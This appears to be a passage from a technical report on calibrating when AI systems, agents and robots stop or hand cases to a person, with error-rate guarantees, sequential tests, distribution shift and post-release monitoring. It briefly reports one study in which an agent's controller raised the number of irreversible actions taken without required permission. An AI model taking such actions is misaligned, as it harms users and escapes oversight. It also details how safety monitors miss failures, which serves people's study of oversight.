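Holding both rates at 5% would require a point above the score's ROC curve. Neither more calibration data nor another rule based on the same score can achieve this. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, restated in *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems*, the best rule under a limit on false alarms compares the ratio of the two probability densities with a threshold. In the running example, that ratio rises steadily with the variance, so a single cut-off on the variance is already the best rule.

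For normally distributed scores with equal spread, each error limit requires a minimum distance between the threshold and one of the two means, and the means must be at least the sum of those distances apart. For a 5% limit on both rates, the sum is 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99. The means in the example are only 1.5 standard deviations apart.

Real scores can fall further short of this than those in the example. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) fits normal distributions to the scores of an error detector for a language model that answers science questions. The AUROC is about 0.69. At one cut-off, the detector flags 57% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. By the same fit, reducing missed stops to 5% of wrong answers would require withholding about 83% of right answers.

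Tong and colleagues' NP-ROC bands show which pairs of error rates are achievable before a designer chooses a target. For each cut-off, the band gives an upper bound on the more serious error and a range for the other. They tried this on 6,365 records used to predict state-led mass killings. Only 60 of the records preceded a killing. For users who wanted at most 40% false alarms, the band for their best method suggested a limit of 20% on missed killings, at 90% confidence. No score could have achieved a 5% limit, because only 30 killings were left for calibration, too few to certify any limit below 7.4%. The bounds apply to each cut-off separately, so a designer who chooses a target after looking at the band should confirm it on new data.

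If no threshold achieves both target rates, the designer can look for a better score. Combining two scores that are as good as the one in the example and have independent errors would reduce false stops from 56% to 32% at 5% missed stops. Getting both rates to 5% would take five such scores. Scores computed from the same model usually share some errors, so the gain would be smaller.

Another option is a third outcome between answering and stopping. The designer sets a low cut-off from the failures and a high one from the right answers. Between the two, the system gathers more information, for example by asking the user a question or ordering another scan. With 5% limits in the running example, the cases divide as follows:

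| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 398 | 5 | 403 |
| Gather more information | 457 | 51 | 508 |
| Hand to a person immediately | 45 | 44 | 89 |

Of the 100 mistakes, 5 go straight through, and of the 900 right answers, 45 go straight to a person. But half of all cases need extra work, and the limits do not cover what happens to them afterwards. If the system then let half of the 51 uncertain mistakes through, the missed-stop rate would rise to about 30%. The designer therefore has to calibrate the whole procedure, including the second decision on uncertain cases.

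The remaining option is to allow more missed stops. Raising the limit from 5% to 10% reduces false stops from 56% to 41%, and raising it to 20% reduces them to 26%.

### Unanimous wrong answers in model debates

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two stop rates can vary under one guarantee. Three language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, debated multiple-choice questions over four rounds. In each round, every model received a summary of the others' previous answers and gave a probability for each option.

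Agreement was a poor sign of correctness. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 test questions from eight subjects in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. After debate, they all chose the same wrong answer on 469 of these (24%), which left no disagreement for a variance score to detect.

The researchers averaged the three models' probabilities and kept every option above a cut-off. They calibrated the cut-off on half the questions in each subject so that the remaining options would include the right answer at least 95% of the time on average. The system gives an answer if only one option remains and passes the options to a person if several do. The table shows how often several options remained after the last round when the models were unanimous.

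| Questions | Unanimous and wrong: stopped | Unanimous and right: stopped |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, all eight subjects | 81.9% of 586 | 31.9% of 3,434 |
| – Mathematics | 11.4% of 35 | 0.6% of 631 |
| – Physics | 70.7% of 58 | 8.4% of 570 |
| – Health | 88.1% of 67 | 69.3% of 335 |
| – Law | 97.5% of 162 | 95.9% of 344 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 90.8% of 1,042 | 74.2% of 3,139 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 87.3% of 63 | 61.6% of 190 |

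The overall figure is 81.9%, but the system behaves very differently across subjects. In law it stops on almost everything, right or wrong, and in mathematics on almost nothing. The difference arises because the guarantee is that the set contains the right option 95% of the time. After the debate, a majority vote gets about a third of law questions wrong, so the set has to include many options to meet the guarantee. The cut-off for keeping an option in law is therefore an average probability of just 0.3%. In mathematics, where the vote is right 94% of the time, the cut-off is 26%.

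When the only option left in the set is wrong, the set does not contain the right answer. At any round fixed in advance, the guarantee limits such cases to at most 5% of questions on average. It therefore limits the joint error, which is the share of all questions where the system lets a mistake through, but not the missed-stop rate, which is the share of mistakes it lets through. In mathematics, the system let through 31 of the 35 unanimous mistakes, a missed-stop rate of 89%, but those 31 were only 4.6% of the 676 questions.

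To limit missed stops directly, the researchers could have calibrated on unanimous wrong answers alone. The test half of the mathematics questions contained about 35 of these. If the calibration half contained as many, that would be enough to certify a 10% limit at 95% confidence, but not a 5% one.

Simple cut-offs performed about as well as the conformal sets. Stopping whenever the highest average probability was below 95% caught 79.4% of the unanimous wrong answers on MMLU-Pro, but also stopped 26.8% of the right ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the advantages of their method are its coverage guarantee and the shortlist of options it gives the reviewer. They caution that these figures describe decisions after the last round. In their proposed system, the debate ends as soon as one option remains, so the system may already have given a wrong answer that a decision after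 the last round would have stopped.

### Simulated and provoked failures

When real failures are scarce, a designer may create artificial ones, for example by asking trick questions, corrupting inputs or running a robot in a simulator. The guarantee then applies to failures of that kind, and carries over to real failures only if both have the same score distribution or the artificial ones are harder to detect.

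In the running example, real failures have a mean log-variance of 1.5. If provoked failures were more obvious, with a mean of 2.5, a cut-off set to miss 5% of them would miss 26% of the real ones. If they were subtler, with a mean of 0.5, a cut-off set the same way would miss only 0.4% of real failures but withhold 87% of right answers.

Obvious failures are usually easier to produce, so tests probably overestimate how many failures a method catches more often than they underestimate it. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic detector of made-up statements in financial text with human labels on 50 samples. The detector missed 1.1% of overt fabrications but about 46% of subtler ones, such as figures of the wrong magnitude. The check was small and covered a detector rather than an uncertainty score, but a designer who had tested the detector only on overt fabrications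 would have greatly overestimated it.

Setting the cut-off from the failures of an older, smaller model carries a similar risk. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that smaller language models disagree more, so their failures may have higher variance than the new model's. The cut-off would then be too permissive.

Simulation is easier to defend when failures arise in it on their own. Feldman and colleagues allow simulated runs but advise choosing starting conditions that match those expected in use. The simulator must also reproduce whatever causes the real failures. If a robot drops objects because of glare on its camera and the simulator has no glare, the simulated runs will never include that failure, however many there are.

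Reweighting can correct some of the differences between the set of questions that produced the failures and the set the system will face. Nie and colleagues keep each failure with a probability that reflects how typical it is of the new set, which they estimate from examples of both sets. This can give a rare kind of failure more weight, but it can't account for kinds that are missing from the original failures.

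A designer can use a few real failures to check whether provoked failures are a good substitute. Suppose the designer sets a cut-off that misses 5% of provoked failures, then tests it on 20 real ones. If it also misses 5% of real failures, it will miss four or more of the 20 only 1.6% of the time. If it misses 26%, as in the example above, it will do so about 80% of the time. The test is much less useful for confirming that a substitute is good, because even if the system stops on all 20 real failures, the 95% upper bound on its missed-stop rate is still 14%.

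## Stopping rules applied step after step

Agents and robots make many decisions in a row, and a threshold that seems strict enough for one step may not be for a whole task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the system would get all of them right, and the false-stop rate is 5% per step. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false stop is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Over 100 steps it is 99%.

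Uncaught mistakes also accumulate. In the running example, the system answers 5.6% of cases wrongly. If each case were a step in a 20-step task, and a person corrected every step at which the system stopped, 68% of tasks would still contain at least one uncaught wrong action.

How much harm this does depends on the mistake. A robot that misses a grasp can often try again, and the failed attempt gives its monitor more chances to detect the error. If a mistake affected five steps with independent scores, a cut-off that misses 56% of errors at each step would miss all five only about 6% of the time. But one missed stop can make the whole task fail if the action is irreversible, such as deleting a database, or leads to situations that the system cannot handle.

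The steps of a real task are rarely independent. An object that is hard to see at one step is usually hard to see at the next, and each action changes the system's later inputs. With a false-stop rate of 5% per step, the share of 20-step tasks with a false stop can range from 5%, if the same tasks have one at every step, to 100%, if every task has exactly one.

Limiting the false-stop probability to 0.25% per step would keep the probability of at least one false stop in 20 steps within 5%, even if the steps are dependent, because that probability is never more than the sum of the 20 separate probabilities. But in the running example, this limit raises the log-variance cut-off from 1.645 to 2.81 and the missed-stop rate from 56% to 90%.

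### One score for each episode

The designer can usually do better by calibrating on *episodes*, which are complete attempts at a task. As in the robot monitor FIPER, the designer runs the system without any stops and records the highest uncertainty score in each of the n episodes that succeed. The cut-off is then the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these scores, the same rank used for single right answers.

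The system stops during an episode if and only if the episode's highest score exceeds the cut-off. Each episode therefore counts as one case, and on average the system interrupts at most a fraction α of the episodes that would have succeeded. Only the episodes have to be exchangeable, so the steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way.

The drawback is that thousands of steps may amount to only a few dozen cases. The earlier minimums for a 5% limit, 19 cases to meet it on average and 59 to meet it with 95% confidence, now apply to successful episodes. New episodes must also be similar in length to the recorded ones, because a longer episode has more chances to produce a high score.

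*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used episode-level calibration in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. At each step, a language model lists four possible actions, KnowNo adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model gives each option a probability. The robot keeps every option above a cut-off, acts if only one remains, and asks a person to choose if several remain.

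KnowNo scores each recorded multi-step task by the lowest probability the model gave to the correct option at any step. If the correct options got 80%, 35% and 60%, the task's score is 35%, and any cut-off up to 35% would have kept the correct option at all three steps. The designer chooses a cut-off that enough recorded tasks pass, which limits the share of new tasks in which the robot ever discards the correct option. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios and aimed for 99% confidence. The guarantee assumes the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen actions.

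KnowNo was tested on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. Over 50 trials, it planned correctly in 76% and completed the task in 74%, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked for help. KnowNo's guarantee limits how often tasks fail but not how often help is requested, and the robot asked in 92% of trials. It asked at 58% of steps, and if three steps were independent, that rate would lead to at least one request in 93% of trials.

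### Cut-offs that change during an episode

A robot's uncertainty score often starts low and rises as it works, so a constant cut-off may be too lenient at the start. A *time-varying band* gives each step t its own cut-off,

γ(t) = μ(t) + k × s(t),

where μ(t) is the average score at that step in successful runs and s(t) sets the relative width of the band. The designer estimates both from one part of the successful runs. For each remaining run, the designer finds the largest value of (score − μ(t)) / s(t) over all steps, then uses the rank rule on these values to choose k. Each run again contributes one number, so the false-stop guarantee is the same as before.

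Suppose the average score rises from 1 to 5 during a run and k × s(t) is always 2. The band's cut-off at the first step is then 3, so it stops a robot whose score is 4 at that step, while a constant cut-off of 7 would not stop it.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compared several kinds of cut-off in FIPER. FIPER raises an alarm when its scores for the unfamiliarity of the robot's observations and the entropy of its sampled actions are both too high. It sums each score over recent steps so that a single odd moment is less likely to trigger an alarm.

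They used no failed runs, because provoking failures can damage a robot and nobody can list every way it might fail. The guarantee therefore covers only false stops. The table shows average results over five tasks, with each run counted as one case.

| Cut-off | Guarantee on false stops | False-stop rate | Missed-stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from the highest score in each run | Yes | 13% | 41% |
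| Time-varying band | Yes | 16% | 28% |
| Set separately at each step | No | 35% | 9% |

Römer and colleagues chose the type of cut-off that did best on a measure combining accuracy and early warning. That type is set separately at each step and lacks the guarantee, so the guarantee does not cover their main results.

The other two versions also exceeded their false-stop limits, which averaged 5.5%. Most test runs took place under deliberately altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size, so the guarantee did not apply to them. Two of the five tasks had only ten calibration runs, too few to guarantee any limit below 9%. The researchers also used the same runs to train the unfamiliarity score and to set its cut-off. They acknowledge that the proof does not allow this.

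Small calibration sets are common in robotics because each run takes time. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) set time-varying bands with a 5% limit on false stops for two-armed robots that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. For five of their eight bands on real robots, they used only 12 to 18 successful runs to set the width. Even a band just wide enough to contain all those runs would have an average false-stop rate of 5.3% to 7.7%.

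In simulation, Xu and colleagues had hundreds of successful runs, and bands built from runs under ordinary conditions still worked after they moved a camera partway through a run. On the real robots, the monitor often flagged most runs, including successful ones, when the towel started crumpled or was a new colour. The researchers argue that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures. Using a separate band for each condition helped, but each band requires successful runs under its condition.

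*SAFE* (2025) tests whether a band set on successful runs of some tasks also works on new tasks. Its monitor is a small network that predicts failure from the internal activations of a general-purpose robot model. On three of five benchmarks, the false-stop rate exceeded the limit. The monitor still ranked runs better than action variance did. Its AUROC on unfamiliar tasks averaged 0.78 over four simulated benchmarks, compared with 0.71 for the variance of ten sampled actions.

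Failed runs usually continue until a time limit, whereas successful ones end early, so a monitor can appear to detect failures just by measuring elapsed time. *SAFE* corrects for this in its main simulated comparison by cutting all runs of a task to the same length. Xu and colleagues found a related problem with STAC, an earlier method that adds up inconsistencies between a robot's successive plans and uses a constant cut-off. On a simulated task of placing a nut on a peg, successful runs took 151 steps on average, but STAC's average detection time was 352 steps with the constant cut-off, compared with 119 with a time-varying band.

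Some systems add a second check to reduce false stops. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) sets a conformal cut-off on an anomaly score, then has a vision-language model dismiss anomalies that look harmless. Because this filter can only remove alarms, any limit on false stops remains valid, but the filter can never reduce missed stops and increases them whenever it dismisses a real failure.

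### Adding up evidence over steps

A cut-off on the highest score does not account for how often high scores occur. Suppose a monitor marks each step as either normal or suspicious, and it marks 20% of steps as suspicious in successful episodes and 60% in failed ones. About 99% of successful 20-step episodes will contain at least one suspicious step, so the highest score barely helps to tell them from failed ones. The number of suspicious steps is much more informative.

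A *sequential test* adds up this evidence and allows the system to check it after every step. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply one to language-model agents, using scores from a separate model that judges each action. After step t, they compute

M(t) = p_fail(S₁, …, S_t) / p_success(S₁, …, S_t),

the probability density of the scores so far in failing episodes divided by their density in successful ones. In the example, if steps are independent, each suspicious step multiplies M by 60/20 = 3 and each normal step multiplies it by 40/80 = 0.5.

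M starts at 1. In an episode that will succeed, its average stays there, because 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. *Ville's inequality* then limits the probability that M ever becomes large:

Pr[M(t) ≥ 1/α at any step] ≤ α.

M behaves like a player's money in a fair betting game. A player who starts with £1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, however long the game lasts, so the system limits false stops to 5% by stopping when M reaches 20. Each suspicious step triples M, so three in a row are enough (3³ = 27). A failing episode with the usual mixture of steps takes roughly eight steps to reach the limit.

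Ordinary significance tests lack this property. A 5% test repeated after every step has many chances to give a false alarm, just as a 5% cut-off does. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that ordinary p-values can lose their guarantee when earlier results influence whether testing continues. *E-values*, the family of statistics that includes M, remain valid when multiplied over time.

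The cut-off of 1/α requires the exact densities, which nobody knows in practice. Sadhuka and colleagues train a classifier for each step to predict success from the scores so far, and convert its output into an estimate of M. Because this estimate may be wrong, they set the cut-off with the binomial rule from the previous section instead of Ville's inequality, applying the rule to the highest estimated M in each successful calibration episode. With 100 successful episodes, a 5% limit and 95% confidence, the cut-off is the second-highest of these values. If the estimate of M is poor, the system catches fewer failures, but the limit on false stops still holds.

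This approach can also catch more failures. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), the calibrated cut-off can be much less conservative than 1/α, but it fails for some calibration sets. Sadhuka and colleagues found that, across six datasets and three agents, their test controlled false alarms better and detected more failures than cut-offs on the original scores. On one dataset, ending doubtful episodes early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

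A designer who wants to limit missed stops can swap the two hypotheses, so that the test assumes an episode will fail and looks for evidence that it will succeed. Calibrating this test requires failed episodes. Because the test initially assumes that every episode will fail, a person or a sandbox has to contain the agent's actions until there is enough evidence that the episode will succeed.

Sequential tests can also check a threshold while the system is in use. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) runs one test for each of 15 candidate thresholds on a stream of questions and updates it as results arrive. Each test starts from the hypothesis that the selective error is too high. It multiplies a running total by

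1 − λX,

where λ is the size of the bet and X works like the net loss used earlier for selective error. The total therefore grows with right answers, whose net loss is negative, and shrinks with wrong ones.

With a 5% target and the largest permitted bet, 59 right answers in a row raise the total from 1 to above 20. A fixed calibration set at 95% confidence has the same minimum. A single wrong answer at that bet permanently reduces the total to zero, so smaller bets are safer if some errors are likely. The test allows later cases to depend on earlier ones, but it requires the outcome of every case that the candidate threshold would let through.

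### How stopping changes the data

Those outcomes are often missing, because once a person takes over from an agent, nobody learns whether the agent would have completed the task. With diagnosis, by contrast, a doctor can still compare the answer the system withheld with the correct one.

Suppose the cases in the running example are actions, and the log records outcomes only for the 911 that the system carried out. Of these, 855 were right. If a designer resets the cut-off to stop 5% of those 855, the system stops them in addition to the right actions that the old cut-off already stopped, so the true false-stop rate rises to 9.75%. Each further reset stops another 5% of the remaining right actions. By the tenth cut-off, the system stops 40% of right actions, although the rate calculated from the log appears to be 5% each time.

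Recorded mistakes are also unrepresentative because they all got past the old cut-off, so they have lower scores than mistakes in general. A designer who sets a missed-stop limit from them alone will choose a stricter cut-off than necessary.

One remedy is to let a random tenth of the cases that would be stopped go ahead, and to count each of them ten times. In the running example, this releases about 9 of the 89 stopped cases, and about 4 of those 9 would be wrong. That may be acceptable for file edits that the agent can undo, but not for payments.

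The limit set from unaided episodes covers only the first stop. Until then, the monitored system behaves just as it would without a monitor, but once a person steps in and hands control back, it may be in a situation that never occurs in unaided episodes. KnowNo can allow for several requests for help in one task because its calibration data follow the correct action at every step. With correct help, the robot also takes the correct actions until it first discards the correct option.

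In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use a simulator to obtain the missing outcomes. They saved 1,036 decision points from ToolSandbox, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. For each permitted kind of action, such as asking the user, looking something up or making an irreversible change, they started the agent from a copy of the decision point, forced it to take that kind of action, and then let it finish the task unaided. They used the 3,115 resulting outcomes to train a controller that can override the agent's choice of the next kind of action.

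These data show what happens after one override, but not after several. When the controller could intervene throughout a task, it did so at 93% of decision points, and the agent's score fell by 0.071. Liu and colleagues then added a hand-over threshold, k, which is a count rather than an uncertainty score. After proposing the same kind of action k times in a row, the controller withdraws and the agent (not a person) finishes the task alone. A larger k therefore means more overrides. The table shows the change in score relative to an agent with no controller.

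| k | Overrides, development tasks | Change in score | Overrides, new task families | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | +0.038 | 10% | +0.036 |
| 3 | 19% | +0.036 | 20% | +0.023 |
| 4 | 31% | +0.035 | 32% | +0.004 |
| 5 | 44% | +0.012 | 42% | −0.007 |

On tasks from the development pool, values of 2, 3 and 4 worked about equally well. On 89 new task families, only 2 and 3 gave a clear gain. A designer who had seen only the development results might reasonably have chosen 4, which brought almost no benefit on the new tasks.

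Even the gains at lower thresholds are uncertain. In a separate comparison on the new families with k = 3, the confidence intervals for two of three agents included zero once Liu and colleagues accounted for similarities between tasks in the same family. The controller also increased the number of critical errors, meaning irreversible actions without the required permission, in every evaluation for which they report that number.

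The simulated outcomes were also unstable. When Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling three times, the best action changed at 345 of the 725 decision points they could compare. A single recorded outcome per action is therefore a noisy guide to when a controller should step in, even when the simulator can replay the same situation exactly.

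## When calibration data no longer match the cases met in use

Every guarantee so far depends on future cases resembling the calibration set. They may stop resembling it when, for example, customers start asking about a product that didn't exist during calibration. The system may then let through far more errors than its designer promised, even though the model and threshold haven't changed.

The table shows two such changes in the running example, with the cut-off still at a log-variance of 1.645.

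| Cases met in use | False-stop rate | Missed-stop rate | Coverage | Selective error | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration | 5% | 56% | 91.1% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| Model gets 300 of 1,000 wrong | 5% | 56% | 83.3% | 20.2% | 16.8% |
| 100 of 1,000 are unfamiliar, with confident errors | 5% | 77% | 91.5% | 15.9% | 14.5% |

In the second row, as in the earlier example, the model makes three times as many mistakes, but the score distributions for right and wrong answers don't change. Both stop rates stay the same, while selective error rises from 6.1% to about 20%.

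In the third row, the model gets every unfamiliar case wrong, but the variances of these cases look like those of right answers, so the system abstains on only 5 of the 100. Coverage barely changes, so someone who monitored only how often the system abstains would notice the first problem but not this one.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

Variance can be low on unfamiliar cases because networks with the same design and training data can share an error. Other uncertainty scores fail in the same way. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that choose from a list of options. On two unfamiliar tasks, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories and financial tweets into 20, the smaller model was wrong in 30% to 60% of the answers that ranked in its most confident 5%.

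The correct option was also removed from some questions, so every remaining option was wrong. The larger model, with a learned uncertainty score and a certified threshold, abstained on only 17% of these questions.

Saeed and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a new input was by its distance from known examples in the model's internal representation. Adding this distance to the learned score led to more breaches of the error limit. On its own, the distance ranked errors hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger). How closely a question resembles the calibration data does not reliably indicate how hard it is.

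*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns laser-based object detectors, notes that the loss of a guarantee can be bounded when data are not exchangeable. If a tenth of cases are of a new kind and the rest are as before, the joint error can rise by at most 10 percentage points, because at worst the system answers all the new cases wrongly. In the third row of the table, it rises by 8.9 points.

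Selective error can rise much further. Suppose a cautious system used to answer 10% of cases, all correctly. If 10% of cases are now unfamiliar and the system answers all of them wrongly, it gives 90 right answers and 100 wrong ones per 1,000 cases, a selective error of about 53%.

### Certified thresholds on shifted tasks

Saeed and colleagues tested how often certified thresholds fail in practice. They set the thresholds with Learn then Test, aiming for a selective error of at most 10%. They calibrated on four familiar tasks and two stand-ins for unfamiliar ones, then tested on nine shifted datasets with three training runs each. The table shows how many of these 27 tests exceeded the limit, with average coverage in brackets. The tests are not independent because they share questions.

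| Score and threshold | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability, certified | 15 (43%) | 5 (56%) |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified | 5 (38%) | 3 (56%) |
| Conformal sets, answering if one option remains | 14 (54%) | 9 (74%) |
| Full learned score, stricter of two certified thresholds | 3 (33%) | 2 (53%) |

The learned score did much better than the top probability on the smaller model, although the certification was identical. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single cut-off on the top probability does not carry over between tasks with 4 options and tasks with 77, whereas the learned score adjusts for the number of options. The conformal sets have a different guarantee, that the set contains the right option, so their breaches are not surprising.

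The last row uses the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on familiar tasks and one on the stand-ins. This rule had the fewest breaches, but Saeed and colleagues found it only by analysing their results afterwards, so it needs a fresh test. With a 5% limit, thresholds certified on familiar tasks alone had almost no breaches, but only because the models abstained on nearly everything.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

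Sometimes the mix of inputs changes, but the model is as likely as before to be wrong on any given input. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. A designer can correct for it by giving each calibration case the weight

w(x) = (density of x in use) / (density of x in calibration).

Suppose the calibration set has 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones, while the cases in use are half easy and half hard. An easy case then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a hard one a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. At some cut-off, the system gives these answers:

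| | Answered | Wrong | Weighted answered | Weighted wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 760 | 15 | 475 | 9.4 |
| Hard | 100 | 20 | 250 | 50 |
| Total | 860 | 35 | 725 | 59.4 |

The selective error is 4.1% on the calibration set but 8.2% after weighting, so the cut-off breaks a 5% limit in use.

Binomial bounds do not apply to weighted counts. The designer can instead keep each calibration case with a probability proportional to its weight, which here means keeping every hard case and a quarter of the easy ones. The 400 or so cases that remain can be treated as a sample from the new mix, so the earlier tests work on them.

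The number of usable calibration cases falls quickly as the change grows. If only 10 of the 1,000 calibration cases were hard, the designer could keep about 10 easy ones, and 20 cases are too few to certify a 5% error rate at 95% confidence. Aldirawi and colleagues also warn that large density ratios may require larger calibration sets. Weighting cannot represent a kind of case that never occurs in the calibration set.

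Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the original reweighting method for conformal prediction needs the density ratio that supplies its weights to be known or very accurately estimated. If the weights are estimated, a finite-sample guarantee must also allow for the estimation error.

A few hundred labels from the new source may help more than reweighting the old calibration set. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, calibrated a threshold for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU-Pro and applied it to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With a 10% error limit, the model answered 29% of the science questions under the old threshold and 38% after reweighting. It answered 56% after calibration on 100 labelled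 science questions, and 70% after calibration on 500. With 25 it answered none, because a 10% limit requires more than 25 labelled questions.

### Correcting for changed class frequencies

In a flu epidemic, more patients have flu, but the symptoms of flu stay the same. This is an example of *label shift*, in which the classes change in frequency but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. In *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018) adjust the model's probabilities for this shift before deciding which cases to abstain on.

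The adjustment is Bayes' rule. If the share of patients with flu rises from p to q, each patient's odds of having flu are multiplied by

[q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)].

When the prevalence of flu rises from 10% to 30%, a patient's odds of having flu are multiplied by 3.86. A patient whose probability of flu would have been 8% before the epidemic now has a probability of 25%. If an error is ten times as bad as a review, a model following Chow's rule can answer "no flu" at 8% but must refer the patient to a doctor at 25%.

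Shrikumar and colleagues estimate the new frequency without labels, using a 2002 method by Saerens and colleagues. The method starts from the old frequency, adjusts every patient's probability, averages the adjusted probabilities to estimate the new frequency, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. It requires well-calibrated probabilities and symptoms that follow the same pattern within each class as before.

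Shrikumar and colleagues then use the adjusted probabilities to estimate how abstaining on particular cases would change the user's chosen measure, such as the share of ill patients detected at a fixed false-alarm rate. In their simulations of label shift, the adjustment also tended to help several simpler abstention rules. The exception was a rule whose thresholds came from a search on validation data, because those thresholds may not suit the new class frequencies. Their framework is designed to maximize performance within a limit on abstentions and does not certify an error rate.

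A raw variance cannot be adjusted in this way because it is not a class probability. But if the two stop rates are known and stable, the share of cases on which the system abstains reveals the model's new error rate, e. In the running example,

share stopped = 5% × (1 − e) + 44% × e = 5% + 39% × e.

If the system starts to stop 16.7% of cases, e must be 30%. But with the confident errors in the first table, the system stops 8.5% of cases, and the formula gives an error rate of 9% when the true rate is 19%.

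In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such corrections on classifiers that sort requests to a digital assistant by intent. They set a 10% limit on selective error and raised the share of out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the intent categories, to 30%.

| Threshold | Selective error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 24.7% | not stated |
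| Reweighted, true frequencies | 6.5% | 45.5% |
| Reweighted, estimated frequencies | 13.3% | 68.7% |

Reweighting with the true frequencies brought the error back under the limit, but the system answered fewer than half of the requests. It answered more when the frequencies were estimated, but the error exceeded the limit.

Priye and colleagues also simulated a change that no reweighting can repair. They turned some confident right answers into errors without changing the inputs, so the density ratio was 1 everywhere. This might happen if a company changed its rules, making old answers wrong. When the change affected 5% of cases, using fresh labels brought the selective error back to 8.7%, at 52% coverage. When it affected 10%, the researchers could not certify any threshold, even with fresh labels.

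### Thresholds that adapt to feedback

If the system soon learns whether its answers were right, it can adjust as it goes. Gibbs and Candès proposed this for prediction sets, which miss the true outcome with a target probability α. After each case, their method updates the level it uses:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss makes the next set larger, and a hit makes it slightly smaller.

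For abstention, a designer can apply the same update to the threshold, with scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and errₜ equal to 1 when the system answers wrongly and 0 otherwise. With α = 5% and γ = 0.005, a wrong answer lowers the threshold by 0.00475, and a correct answer or an abstention raises it by 0.00025. One wrong answer therefore cancels 19 such increases. The system needs to learn the outcome only when it answers, because an abstention never counts as a wrong answer.

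Gibbs and Candès prove that after T cases the observed miss rate is within

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

of the target, however the data change. The proof is short. The level αₜ cannot leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ, because below zero the set contains everything and cannot miss, while above one it is empty and must miss. Adding up all the updates then limits how far the total number of misses can stray from αT.

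With their step size of 0.005 and a 10% target, the bound after T cases is 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and one point after about 18,100. A larger step adapts faster but makes the level swing more, so the sets alternate between too wide and too narrow.

They tested the method by predicting how much each of 12 share prices would fluctuate. They show results for four of the shares, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed intervals missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive intervals kept their coverage close to the 90% target. The method also did well on the other eight shares.

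*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. Low error in some months can therefore offset high error in others. Abstention raises a further problem. If the model starts getting everything wrong, the threshold falls until the system answers about one case in 20, always incorrectly. The long-run joint error is then 5%, which meets the target, but the selective error is 100%.

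### Monitoring the error after release

A monitor raises an alarm when the error-rate guarantee no longer seems to hold, but it does not change the threshold. The sequential tests from the previous section suit this task because a designer can check them after every label without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

Suppose the system guarantees a selective error rate of at most 5%, and reviewers label a random sample of its answers. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by 4 for each wrong answer and by 0.842 for each right one, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. If the error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability of ever giving a false alarm is at most 1/20, or 5%.

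If the error rate jumps to 20% at the start of monitoring, the alarm comes after about 25 labels on average. If reviewers check one answer in 20, the system will have given about 500 answers by then, 100 of them wrong.

Small changes take much longer to detect. Detecting a rise to 7% takes about 800 labels even with the best choice of multipliers, or 16,000 answers at the same rate of checking. The multipliers above would usually miss it, since they suit a rise to 20%. Priye and colleagues had similar trouble with a monitor of a different design. When 2.5% of cases changed from right to wrong, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

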